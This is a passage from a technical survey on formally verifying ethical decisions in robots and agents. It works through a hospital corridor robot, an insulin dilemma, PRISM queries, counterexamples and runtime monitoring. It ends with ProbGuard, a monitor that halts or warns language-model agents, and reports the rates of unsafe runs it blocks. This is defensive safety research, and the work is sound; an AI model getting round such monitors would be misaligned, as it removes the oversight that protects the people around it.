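Compared with always passing at once, always waiting avoids 0.0192 collisions per delivery and adds 0.167 late deliveries. That is about 8.7 late deliveries for each collision avoided, so always waiting is better only if c is above 8.7. All three policies tie at exactly that threshold; otherwise, either always passing or always waiting is best. A hospital that raises c from 8.6 to 8.8 therefore switches its robot from always passing to always waiting.

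To let PRISM find the best policy, the engineer adds the expected cost of each action to the model file:

```
const double c;
rewards "harm"
  [pass] true : 0.02*c;
  [wait] true : 0.1;
  [go]   true : 0.001*c;
endrewards
```

The query `R{"harm"}min=? [ F s>=2 ]` then gives the lowest expected total harm, which is 0.1 for c = 5 and about 0.183 for c = 20.

The best argument for expected utility is that it keeps total weighted harm down when a choice comes up many times. Once the hospital has chosen a value for c, any other rule will on average cause at least as much weighted harm over 10,000 deliveries.

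However, the threshold of 8.7 depends on the model's probabilities. In the more detailed model, where half the people wear headphones, always waiting makes the medicine late with probability 0.30, and the threshold rises to about 15.5. With c = 10, the robot waits in the simpler model but pushes past in the more detailed one. This matters for methods that choose a weight by looking at the behaviour it produces. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes one such method for agents that learn from rewards. The designer keeps separate scores for the task and for morality, then combines them with weights that guarantee the best policy is also ethically optimal. In the corridor, "ethically optimal" could mean the fewest collisions, and any c above 8.7 would guarantee that, but only if the model's probabilities are right.

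### The best policy within a moral limit

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, object to mixing a task and an ethical theory in one score. Small changes to the score can change the behaviour a lot, as they do around 8.7, and the designer has to convert between things that may have no common measure. They keep the two apart:

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

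Here V^π is how well policy π does the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies a moral principle. They give three simplified principles, each based on an ethical theory:

- **Forbidden states** (divine command theory): no action may have any chance of leading to a forbidden state.
- **Duties** (prima facie duties, which can conflict): neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance τ.
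- **Examples** (virtue ethics): in each state, the agent may only do what a moral exemplar has done there.

If "collision" is a forbidden state, no policy in the corridor model qualifies, just as none met a bound of zero. The version with duties works better. With a penalty of 1 for a collision and a tolerance of 0.01, the best policy passes at once in 48% of encounters, chosen at random, and always waits in the rest. It delivers with probability 0.903, as calculated earlier, compared with 0.98 without the limit. Svegliato and colleagues call such a loss the price of morality, and measure it in the state where it is largest.

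A random draw then decides whom the robot squeezes past. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) exclude random policies from their method, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in an ethical decision. Without randomness, the best policy within the limit is to wait once and then pass, which delivers with probability 0.8915.

In simulations of a self-driving car on three routes, Svegliato and colleagues found that forbidding high speed reduced the best achievable value, which was based on journey time, by 15% to 20%. Also forbidding normal speed among heavy pedestrian traffic increased the loss to between 21% and 28%. With duties, tripling the tolerance reduced the loss from 16–24% to 7–19%. Following the strictest set of examples, which avoided highways and the areas around a school and a college, led to a loss of between 30% and 94%. A developer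 can use these figures to see how much value is lost by following a rule, but not to determine whether the rule justifies that loss.

They also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to build a car that broke a speed rule at most once per journey on average. When the experts stated the rule as a duty with a tolerance, every resulting policy was the fastest one allowed. When they adjusted the rewards instead, most policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow, and the work took 45 minutes on average instead of 24. The task may have favoured the first method, because the fastest allowed policy averaged exactly one violation. Achieving that average can require choosing at random between actions, but with rewards alone, at least one of the best policies is always non-random.

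The constraint still requires weights. If the robot has one duty to avoid collisions and another to avoid lateness, the two penalties again determine how many late deliveries are as bad as one collision. Some constraints do not use penalties. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) states its constraints in a logic of obligation. Its procedure finds a policy that small permitted changes cannot improve, although a very different policy might be better.

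Discounting is another trap. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in agents that make a series of decisions, gives the usual form of a constrained MDP:

E[ Σ γᵗ · C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

C is the harm counted at each step, γ is a discount factor, and d is the limit on the expected discounted sum of C. With γ = 0.9, a collision ten steps from now counts 35% as much as an immediate one, so a robot can meet a limit of 0.01 even if its probability of colliding at that step is nearly 0.03. The expected sum equals the probability of harm only if γ is 1 and harm is counted at most once per run.

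### Ranking in strict order

A strict ranking needs no conversion between its levels. Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, put avoiding harm ahead of doing good. Their method has two steps:

1. Find the policies that minimise H − (1 − ε)R, where H is the expected harm caused, R is the expected harm later repaired, and ε is between 0 and 1.
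2. Among those policies, pick the one that maximises G − (1 + ε′)D, where G is the good done, D is the good later undone, and ε′ is also between 0 and 1.

Because of ε, repairing a harm never fully cancels it. In the paper's example, the best policy causes one harm and two goods, for a harm score of 1. The second-best causes two harms, repairs one and does two goods, for a score of 1 + ε. The lowest-ranked policy causes two harms and does three goods, the most of the three.

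This rules out harming someone as a means to a greater good, which is the main attraction of a strict order. But it doesn't rank harms against each other. Each violated value counts as 1, and Stojanovski and colleagues leave a hierarchy of values to future work. As with a bound, the result in the corridor depends on how the engineer labels lateness. Their rule makes the robot pass at once if late medicine counts as harm, and always wait if it counts only as a missed good.

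In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) sort utilities into a hierarchy of classes, where any difference in a higher class outweighs everything in the classes below. If collisions are in the top class and lateness is in a lower one, the corridor robot always waits, however ill the patient is.

When policies are compared by probability, the lower classes hardly ever matter, because two policies rarely tie exactly in the top class. If a third kind of policy lowered the collision probability from 0.00083 to 0.00082 but made every delivery late, a strict ranking of probabilities would place it higher. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that higher classes take priority "no matter how remote their probabilities". Their example is someone who gives up a lifetime supply of free apples for a tiny chance of a holiday in Hawaii.

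### The lost insulin

The methods also disagree when lives are at stake. In a case Kolker and colleagues take from the literature, Hal has diabetes and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house. A new supply arrives in two hours.

In each hour that Hal waits, he dies with probability 0.6. His chance of living through both hours is 0.4² = 0.16. If he takes Carla's insulin at once, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with 0.15, only Carla dies with 0.15, and both die with 0.1. Hal could also wait for an hour and then steal if he is still alive:

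| | Wait two hours | Wait one hour, then steal | Steal at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal dies | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Carla dies | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Expected deaths | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The requirement `P<=0.01 [ F "carla_dead" ]` sets a bound on harm to others. It forbids both policies that involve stealing, so Hal has to wait. A bound of 0.1 would let him steal after an hour. Neither bound covers the risk to Hal himself.

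If each death counts −10, stealing at once has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4, so Hal should steal. The answer changes only if Carla's death counts more than 2.36 times as much as Hal's, or if the theft itself is as bad as 0.34 deaths.

**A ban on theft** requires Hal to wait, even if stealing would put Carla at no risk. A bound on harm to Carla also requires him to wait here, but it would allow the theft if she had plenty of insulin.

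### Hypothetical retrospection

Hansson, whose test for justified risks appeared earlier, suggests imagining each way the future could turn out and asking whether the decision would be defensible in each one. Kolker and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between an apple and a coin toss for a holiday in Hawaii. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still defend the choice, because a good chance of a holiday was worth more than an apple. But someone who takes the apple has to admit missing that chance. The coin is the better choice because tossing it is defensible whether the person wins or loses.

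The computer version builds an argument for each policy from each of its possible outcomes: "it was right to use this policy, which led to this outcome". An outcome of another policy attacks the argument if, by some moral theory,

- the other outcome is better, and
- the other policy also had the better prospects when the decision was made.

The second condition protects a good decision that had bad luck. If some policy faces no attacks, it wins. Otherwise the winner is the policy with the lowest non-acceptability:

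N(π) = Σ P(h) · k(h)

P(h) is the probability of outcome h, and k(h) is the number of theories by which another policy attacks it. The formula printed in the 2025 work counts every attacking argument separately, but the reported scores are consistent with counting each theory only once. The user can also rank the theories, so that a higher-ranked theory that favours a policy blocks attacks from lower-ranked ones.

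Kolker and colleagues first compare waiting with stealing at once, using expected utility and a ban on theft as theories of equal rank:

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Attack by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | none |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | utility |
| Steal | Both live | 0.6 | ban on theft |
| Steal | One or both die | 0.4 | ban on theft |

Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 1.0, so Hal should wait. Utility never attacks stealing, even when both people die, because stealing had the higher expected utility.

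Despite the "equal rank", the ban is practically a veto on stealing here. It attacks every outcome of stealing, so stealing scores 1.0 whatever the other probabilities are. Waiting scores only the probability that Hal dies. Even if his chance of living through the two hours were 1 in 1,000, waiting would score 0.999 and still win.

Retrospection also depends on weights. If utility is the only theory, the policy with the highest expected utility never faces an attack, so the method gives the same result as maximizing expected utility. Suppose instead that the corridor robot has two equally ranked theories, "avoid collisions" and "avoid lateness". Passing at once then scores 0.02, waiting once 0.1085 and always waiting 0.167. The robot passes at once, as it would if c were 1, because ranking the theories equally makes one late delivery as bad as one collision.

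The method has advantages over the others. It can combine theories that score outcomes with those that only permit or forbid. It also returns a policy when every option is bad, whereas Svegliato and colleagues' method may allow none of them. One could also present its arguments to an injured person, explaining that an alternative might have spared them but had worse prospects when the decision had to be made.

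### The insulin experiment

For their experiment, Kolker and colleagues added detail to the case. The new supply arrives after 200 minutes, divided into 10-minute steps. Without insulin, Hal dies with probability 0.6 in each step and Carla with probability 0.1. On the way to Carla's house, Hal gets caught with probability 0.2. He can leave a large amount of money, which covers the cost of the insulin with probability 0.7, or a small amount, which covers it with probability 0.1.

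The software first discards any policy if another does better in at least one respect and no worse in the others. It then applies retrospection to the remaining eight. The model has only 286 combinations of state and time, and each run took less than a tenth of a second.

| Theories | Policy selected | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's interests, equal rank | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's interests first | Steal | 0 |
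| Carla's interests first | Wait | 0 |
| Both interests and a ban on theft, equal rank | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both interests and a ban on theft without compensation | Steal and leave the larger amount | 0.147 |

Here Hal should steal despite the ban, but in the two-hour case he should wait. The scenario's probabilities explain the difference. Hal reaches the insulin only if he avoids arrest and survives two steps, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128. The ban adds this much to the first score (0.109 + 0.128 = 0.237). With compensation, it adds only 30% of that, the share of thefts where the money falls short (0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.147).

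So the ban counts for little because Hal usually dies or gets caught before he can break it. In the two-hour case he always reaches the insulin, and the ban counts in full. It is odd for the weight of an absolute duty to depend on how likely the agent is to succeed in breaking it, since someone who believes that stealing is wrong would presumably object to the attempt too.

The 0.109 appears to come from Carla's risk of dying after a theft, rather than from the chance that Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, as Kolker and colleagues suggest. After a theft, 18 steps remain, and Carla dies during them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.85. Multiplying this by 0.128 gives 0.109. Their definition also rules out an attack on Hal's behalf, since no other policy offered him better prospects. The score therefore measures the harm to Carla, which is useful to know when defending the decision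 to her.

### Where the numbers come from

Each method needs somebody to decide on utilities, penalties, ranks, or a list of what counts as harm. Often the designer simply picks them, as with the scores of 0, 4 and 10 for the robot that guarded a hole.

Kolker and colleagues show how easily such a choice decides the result. In their example, a university library's software could recommend a useful book to a student the night before a test, but only by using other students' borrowing records. The recommendation raises the chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, and those students find out with probability 0.05. If passing scores 1, the software should recommend the book when discovery scores −1 but not when it scores −5. The answer changes at −4.8, and the example gives no basis for choosing between −4 and −5.

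People can state their preferences instead. It is hard to say how many times worse a collision is than late medicine, but the engineer only needs to know whether the answer is above or below 8.7. The engineer could ask, "Would you accept nine more late deliveries to prevent one collision?" The answer may depend on who is asked, because late medicine harms the patient and a collision harms the visitor. Knowing which risks people would accept for themselves also does not settle which risks they may impose on each other.

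Official values come from a similar source. In its 2001 document on tolerable risk, HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that a life has a price of £1 million. Governments use smaller sums for injuries. Suppose a hospital used such values to put a collision at £5,000 and a late delivery at £500 (both invented). The ratio would be 10, and the robot would wait in the simple corridor model and pass in the one with headphones. Official values are public and consistent between projects, but they are averages, and a frail patient has more to lose from a fall than the average person.

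The remaining source is approval by the people concerned. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to stakeholders, meaning owners, regulators or the people affected. Svegliato and colleagues recommend involving a range of stakeholders throughout, and telling users in writing which moral requirements a system follows and what it leaves out. They suggest that when stakeholders disagree, the system should have to satisfy everyone's principles at once. This gives each group a veto, so it may leave no permitted policy. Approval also means little if people see only the weights. A patient who agrees that a collision is "five times as bad" as late medicine may not realise that this makes the robot push past everyone, so people should also see the resulting policy before they approve the weights.

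### Ten injuries and one death

A footnote in the 2025 work by Kolker and colleagues gives a common objection to utilities. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, then ten injuries are as bad as one death, which many people find wrong. Lowering the score for a death to −1,000 only raises the equivalent number of injuries to 100.

Utility classes are one way to weigh deaths against injuries. If deaths are in a higher class, no number of injuries is as bad as one death. But then a policy that lowers the chance of a death by one in a billion is better than one that prevents a million broken bones. Hardly anyone lives by that rule, since people accept a small risk of death just to drive to a shop.

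The philosopher Alastair Norcross turned this tension into a puzzle, which Beckers and colleagues discuss. Most people think that one premature death is worse than five million moderate headaches. They also accept that five million people may each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying by driving to buy headache tablets, so the headaches seem worse than the risk. But if a poisonous gas exposed five million people to the same risk, most would think that worse than a single death, since about five people would die. These three judgements can't all fit into one consistent ranking.

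Beckers and colleagues reply that the judgements are not circular, because people ignore the danger of driving, which is familiar, and exaggerate the danger of the gas, which is new and frightening. This explains the judgements but does not justify them, since about five people die in both cases. A defender of expected utility can conclude that people do trade deaths against minor harms and only dislike making the rate explicit.

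A single scale is fairly harmless if the robot's model contains only bruises and late painkillers, because the disputed trade never arises. If one policy causes many minor injuries and another carries a small risk of death, the engineer should report the probabilities of injury and death separately, because a combined score would hide the choice from the people who have to approve it.

### Adding up harm across people

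Even when the utilities for each person are agreed, adding them up can mislead. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. The first harms people at random, while the second harms only members of one poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently. Similarly, harming one named person for certain seems worse than giving each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

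One proposed remedy is to transform each person's probability of harm pᵢ with a weighting function w before adding:

total = w(p₁) + … + w(pₙ)

Beckers and colleagues use probability weighting to explain why people want driverless cars to drive at the speed limit. In their example, a trip at the limit has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. Arriving on time has a utility of 1, arriving later 0.9, and a death −1,000,000. Expected utility is then about 0 at the limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, so the car should drive at the lower speed. If the weighting function w turns the probability of a crash into 0, driving at the limit scores higher, at 1 versus 0.9.

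That describes how drivers think, but it is a dangerous rule for a manufacturer. A fleet that makes a million trips a day would kill about one person a day at the limit and one every two days at the lower speed, and the weighting would erase this difference. Beckers and colleagues mention the same kind of error in the other direction, when many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and more people died as a result.

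A weighting that exaggerates small probabilities also fails to capture the concern about singling someone out. If w maps 0.001 to 0.005 and leaves 1 unchanged, then exposing 1,000 people to a risk of 0.001 each gives a weighted sum of 5, while harming one person for certain gives 1. Minimizing the weighted sum therefore means choosing to harm the one person.

Their other remedy has the modeller list in advance the groups that a policy must not burden unfairly. The score is the sum of everybody's harm, plus a penalty α if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the overall average by more than β. In the corridor with headphones, a policy of waiting once and then passing has a 0.0313 probability of hitting a person who cannot hear the robot, against an average of 0.0161. The penalty applies if β = 0.01 but not if β = 0.02. Unlisted groups get no protection. If every policy unfairly burdens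 some listed group, they all incur the penalty, and only the sum of harms distinguishes them.

The choice of baseline for harm also matters. If a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by for his organs, summing utilities would favour doing so. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's current state of health as the default, so taking the organs harms the passer-by, while leaving him alone harms nobody. Under the same default, a medicine robot's late deliveries would never count as harm, just as the doctor who treats nobody did no harm under a default of "no treatment". The robot's default should therefore be on-time delivery.

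All these sums assume a list of the people who count. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) makes this list, the moral community, an explicit part of the model. It extends the constraint method to act utilitarianism, the Golden Rule and the veil of ignorance (choosing without knowing which of the affected people one will be). The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the number of people included, so an engineer has a technical reason to keep the list short. The patient waiting for the medicine is easy to leave out because they never appear in front of the robot's camera.

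## What to do when the check fails, and after deployment

When a check fails, the fault may lie in the policy, the model or the bound. If the robot squeezes past people needlessly, the engineer should change its policy. If the check fails only because people in the model behave in impossible ways, the engineer should correct the model instead. The quickest way to find the fault is to read the runs behind the failure, which a model checker can list.

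### Reading a counterexample

When a program breaks a rule, an ordinary model checker prints one run that breaks it. One run is often not enough to show that the probability of harm exceeds a bound, because the bound allows some harm. A probabilistic counterexample is therefore a set of harmful runs whose probabilities add up to more than the bound. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) credits this definition to Han and Katoen, who introduced it for Markov chains.

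Suppose the corridor robot waits once and then passes, and the bound on collisions is 0.005. Its collision probability of 0.0085 comes from two runs:

| Run | Probability |
|---|---|
| Wait, still blocked, pass, collision | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 |
| Wait, clear, go, collision | 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 |

The first run exceeds the bound by itself, so it is a complete counterexample. If the bound were 0.008, a counterexample would have to include both runs. *Debugging of Markov Decision Processes (MDPs) Models* (2016) defines the "most indicative" counterexample as the one with the highest total probability among those with the fewest runs.

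If the robot's choices have not been fixed, the engineer can take the policy with the highest probability of harm and look for a counterexample in its Markov chain, as *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) explains. If the requirement is that the medicine arrives with at least a given probability, the counterexample is a set of runs in which it does not arrive.

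**The policy.** Squeezing past accounts for 94% of the risk in the table, and the robot could have waited again instead. The minimum harm probability is 0.00083, well below 0.005, so a better policy exists.

**The bound.** The robot that always waits fails the long-stay patient's bound of 0.0002 per encounter, because the run "wait, clear, go, collision" alone has probability 0.0005. The robot does nothing careless in that run, and no other policy in the model is safer. The engineer should first check the unit of the bound, and then ask whether the robot has to meet this patient so often. Raising the bound only because the robot fails it would make the check pointless.

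A check can fail because the model allows behaviour that never happens. Suppose the probability that the medicine is late must be at most 0.3, and the model lets the person stand still indefinitely. A robot that always waits fails. The smallest counterexample has four runs, in which the medicine becomes late during the first, second, third or fourth wait. If observations show that everybody moves by the third wait, the fourth run cannot happen. The other three have a total probability of 0.27, so the robot passes once the engineer corrects the model.

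Some counterexamples contain too many runs to read. The idle robot from the section on computation, which leaves its state with probability one in a million per step, has a 0.5 probability of harm. Refuting a bound of 0.25 takes about 693,000 runs that differ only in how long the robot stood idle. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* objects to using sets of runs as explanations for the same reason. Grouping runs that differ only in how often they repeat a loop helps in such cases.

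A passed check produces no counterexample, so a mistake that makes the robot look safe stays hidden. It is worth listing the most probable harmful runs after a pass too and asking someone who knows the corridor whether an obvious one is missing.

### Meeting two bounds at once

Suppose the hospital sets two bounds: a collision probability of at most 0.01 and a probability of late medicine of at most 0.12. Always passing breaks the first and always waiting breaks the second. Multi-objective synthesis searches for a policy that meets both. In PRISM, the query is

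```
multi(P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ], P<=0.12 [ F "too_late" ])
```

The calculation uses the expected number of times that the robot takes each action. Let w be the expected number of waits and p the probability that the robot ends up squeezing past. The robot is in the "blocked" state once at the start and again after 40% of its waits, and each time it either waits or passes. So p + w = 1 + 0.4w, which gives p = 1 − 0.6w. The two bounds become

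- 0.02p + 0.0005w ≤ 0.01 (collision)
- 0.1w ≤ 0.12 (late)

Both hold if w is between about 0.87 and 1.2, which means that p is between 0.28 and about 0.478. In this model the bounds therefore limit only one thing, how often the robot squeezes past, and it can reach the permitted range in different ways:

| Policy | p | Collision | Too late | Both bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pass | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | Fail |
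| Wait once, then pass | 0.4 | 0.0085 | 0.1 | Pass |
| Wait twice, then pass | 0.16 | 0.0039 | 0.14 | Fail |
| Always wait | 0 | 0.00083 | 0.167 | Fail |
| Draw lots at the start: "always pass" with probability 0.4, otherwise "always wait" | 0.4 | 0.0085 | 0.1 | Pass |

The draw works with any probability from 0.28 to about 0.478. Waiting once uses memory instead of chance and gives exactly the same results as a draw with probability 0.4.

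Memory cannot always replace random choice. Without random choice, the robot can only decide how many times to wait before passing, so p must be 0 or a power of 0.4 (1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on). If the hospital tightened the limit on lateness from 0.12 to 0.09, p would have to be between 0.46 and 0.478. No power of 0.4 is in that range, so only a robot that chooses randomly could meet both bounds.

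Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that, in general, a policy may need both memory and random choices. They also showed how to approximate the Pareto curve, which contains the best achievable combinations, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. For the corridor, the curve is a straight line from always passing to always waiting. A hospital would find the curve useful before setting its bounds, because it shows how many more deliveries will be late for each reduction in collisions.

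### The objection to drawing lots

If the robot draws "always pass" and then hits somebody, the hospital has to tell that person that the robot's choice was random. Kolker and colleagues excluded random policies from their planning method partly because of objections like this.

One reply is that a draw treats people equally. Everyone who blocks the corridor has the same risk of 0.0085 before the draw, and lotteries are a familiar way to share a burden that somebody has to bear. But this defence holds only if people have equal claims, and there is good reason to give a frail patient a lower chance of being squeezed past than a healthy porter. The defence also fails if the robot could have met its bounds without a draw, because the burden of the draw was then avoidable.

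Waiting once and then passing may look fairer because it gives everyone a chance to move. In the more detailed model, where half the people wear headphones, it does worse by the people who cannot hear the robot:

| | Draw with probability 0.4 | Wait once, then pass |
|---|---|---|
| Collision, attentive person | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Collision, person with headphones | 0.0159 | 0.0313 |
| Late medicine, average | 0.18 | 0.10 |

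The rule without a draw selects exactly the people who are most likely to get hurt, whereas the draw takes no notice of who they are. The price is more late medicine. (Neither policy meets both of the hospital's bounds in this model, and no other policy does either. With collisions at 0.01, at least 15.5% of deliveries are late.)

The robot could also avoid the draw by following a schedule, passing at once in two deliveries out of five and waiting in the other three. The average over five deliveries is the same as with the draw. But a bound on each delivery fails in the two where the robot passes at once, and a patient who always walks at the same hour might meet the robot only on those. If the engineer chooses a draw, the robot should at least record it so that an investigator can later confirm it was fair.

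### Repairing a policy that maximises reward

Engineers often train a robot to maximise a reward, so they have a policy before they have a bound. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) describes how to change such a policy until it meets an obligation.

The first step is to check whether the agent needs changing. In the logic used for this check, an agent ought to bring something about if every reward-maximising policy guarantees it. A program finds one such policy, deletes all other actions from the model, and calls Storm to check a PCTL formula on the Markov chain that remains. Because this definition makes obligations depend on the rewards, a failure means that the designer's rewards do not lead to the behaviour the designer requires.

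The main example is a drone that carries a heart for transplant across a windy city. The drone moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips in another. It gets 10 points for being at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the highest-reward route crosses a children's playground. The obligation is to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

The repair method calculates how a small change in each action's probability would affect the chance of avoiding the playground, and how it would affect the reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of using this information and similar mixtures:

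- **Mixing two policies.** They blended the reward-maximising policy with the safest one in 100 steps. No blend that met the obligation earned more than the safest policy itself.
- **Averaging the two directions of change.** The probability of avoiding the playground rose to almost 1, but the expected reward fell from 142 to just under 110.
- **Alternating.** The program improves safety while the probability is below 0.75, and reward while it is above. The probability settled around 0.75 and the reward at almost 120.

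The blends did badly because the drone chooses between the two policies again at every step, so it can start on one route and turn back towards the other. Choosing one policy at random at the start of each flight would avoid this. By a rough calculation from the published figures, taking the fast route in a quarter of flights and the safest route in the rest would earn about 118, nearly as much as the best repair. The drone would also deliberately fly over the playground in one flight out of four. A threshold of 0.75 permits this, and the repaired policy uses up the same allowance, though less visibly.

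The repairs were on small models, such as the drone's grid, which has 16 states where the drone can act. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also ran the method on 24 random 12-by-12 grids where the agent had to discover the rewards for itself, but the average probability of meeting the obligation levelled out below the threshold. Their largest model, a cart balancing a pole, had 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions. They checked obligations on it, which took 21 to 25 seconds for each formula they list, but did not repair its policy. Like Makarova and Abbas's procedure, the method can get stuck at a policy that small changes cannot improve.

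Another option was to let the drone cross the playground if it first visited a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo. The best policy through the checkpoint earned less than 40, because a policy without memory cannot change its route after the inspection. With memory, this would have been the better option.

An alternative to repair is a shield, a separate program that blocks any action that would break the obligation. On the random grids, agents that learned behind a shield but updated their policies only for reward never learned to avoid the forbidden states on their own. Without the shield, their average probability of meeting the obligation would have fallen below 0.2. An engineer who relies on a shield therefore has to leave it on and check that it cannot fail.

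### When no policy meets the bounds

If the hospital lowered the allowed probability of late medicine from 0.12 to 0.08, the robot would have to squeeze past at least 52% of the time to be punctual enough, but at most 47.8% of the time to be safe enough. No policy can meet both requirements, so something outside the policy would have to change.

The best remedy is usually to give the robot a new action. Suppose it can ask the person to move, which takes half as long as waiting silently. Asking clears the corridor with probability 0.7, leaves it blocked with probability 0.25 and makes the medicine too late with probability 0.05 (all invented figures). A robot that asks once and then passes has a collision probability of 0.0057 and a 0.05 probability of being late, so it easily meets both bounds.

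The hospital can also reduce exposure by sending the robot through at quieter times or along another corridor. If the check failed because an interval model had wide ranges, more data may settle whether the robot meets the bound. A slower robot with soft bumpers might justify a looser bound on collisions, since fewer collisions would injure anyone, but the people who agreed to the old bound would have to agree to the new one.

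If none of this works, the robot should not do the task. Somebody then has to decide whether to leave the job to porters or accept a robot that misses a bound, which means weighing the different harms as in the previous section. Either way, the record should show that the robot failed the check.

### Updating the check while the robot works

A pass is reliable only while the probabilities used in the check remain accurate, and these can change after deployment, for example when staff stop stepping aside for the corridor robot.

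*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking every claim in a robot's safety argument to a monitor. Some monitors detect broken assumptions, for example about sensor data. Others track a confidence score and reopen the claim if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Engineers then classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain, rerun PRISM where that takes little compute, and review the rest by hand. The team has so far carried out only the pre-deployment part, for a robot that inspects a nuclear store.

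Rerunning a model checker can take too long for a robot that is touching somebody. The alternative is to solve the model once, with variables in place of the uncertain probabilities. For the corridor robot that waits once and then passes, the collision probability is 0.001a + bq, where a is the probability that the corridor clears during the wait, b the probability that it stays blocked, and q the collision probability of passing. The robot then only has to update a and b by counting how often people stay in the way, insert the new values into the formula, and compare the result with the bound.

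Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, designed such a system for a robot arm that helps people put on a jacket. The main danger is that the garment snags. Their Markov chain has ten stages, including dressing, a possible snag, a snag that gets worse undetected, a request for the user's help, the robot's own attempt to free the garment, and giving up. The requirements come from a hazard analysis:

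- The robot gives up with probability at most 0.1.
- It finishes dressing the person with probability at least 0.9.
- It finishes within the planned time with probability at least 0.95.

PRISM and another tool, PARAM, produce the formulas in advance. During dressing, force sensors and the user's spoken feedback update the probabilities:

new estimate = c₀/(c₀ + k) · p₀ + k/(c₀ + k) · (Σ wₗxₗ / Σ wₗ)

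Here p₀ is the original estimate, c₀ is the weight it gets, and k is the number of observations. Each xₗ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The weight wₗ shrinks as an observation ages, so recent observations count for more.

The rate of ageing strongly affects the new estimate. Suppose the original estimate for a snag is 0.1 with a weight of 10, and snags occurred in the last two of ten observations. If all observations count equally, the new estimate is 0.15. If each observation counts half as much as the one after it, the new estimate is 0.43. Fast ageing makes it possible to detect that a user has begun to tire, but it also makes the estimate rise too much after two snags that happened by chance.

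When a result breaks its limit, the robot slows down, applies less force or stops. Stopping also has a drawback, because giving up counts as a failure under the first requirement. If the result showed a high risk of giving up, stopping makes that failure certain.

Solving in advance also adds a new place for mistakes. Rafiq and colleagues print a simplified formula for the probability that a snag gets worse undetected:

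(100·p₃·p₂ + 98·p₂ − 99) / (88·p₂ − 100)

where p₂ is the probability of detecting a possible snag and p₃ the probability that the robot keeps monitoring without acting. For p₂ = 0.9 and p₃ = 0.2, this gives about −0.35, which is not a probability. The condition they state for the formula's validity, 88·p₂ − 100 > 0, would require a detection probability above 1. They limit the results to the range from 0 to 1, so a robot using this formula would treat −0.35 as no risk at all. Before deployment, an engineer should compare any such formula with the model checker's own answer for a few dozen sets of values.

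The evaluation consists of plots of these formulas over ranges of values. The team tested the robot's lower-level reactions, such as slowing down when the user reports pain, in physical dressing trials. The layer that calculates probabilities has not yet controlled a robot.

### Monitoring agents that run on language models

When a large language model picks each of an agent's actions, the agent has no policy that an engineer could translate into a model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead learns a Markov chain from recordings of the agent.

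One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The engineer describes each state by whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. A program then counts transitions in the recordings. With the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, for instance, the next state had the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85%. The program adds 1 to the count of every physically possible transition so that those missing from the recordings do not get a probability of zero.

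PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to the language model's prompt and lets it think again. A higher threshold is stricter. In simulated household tasks, with the small and by now old model GPT-4o mini, the results were:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
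| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

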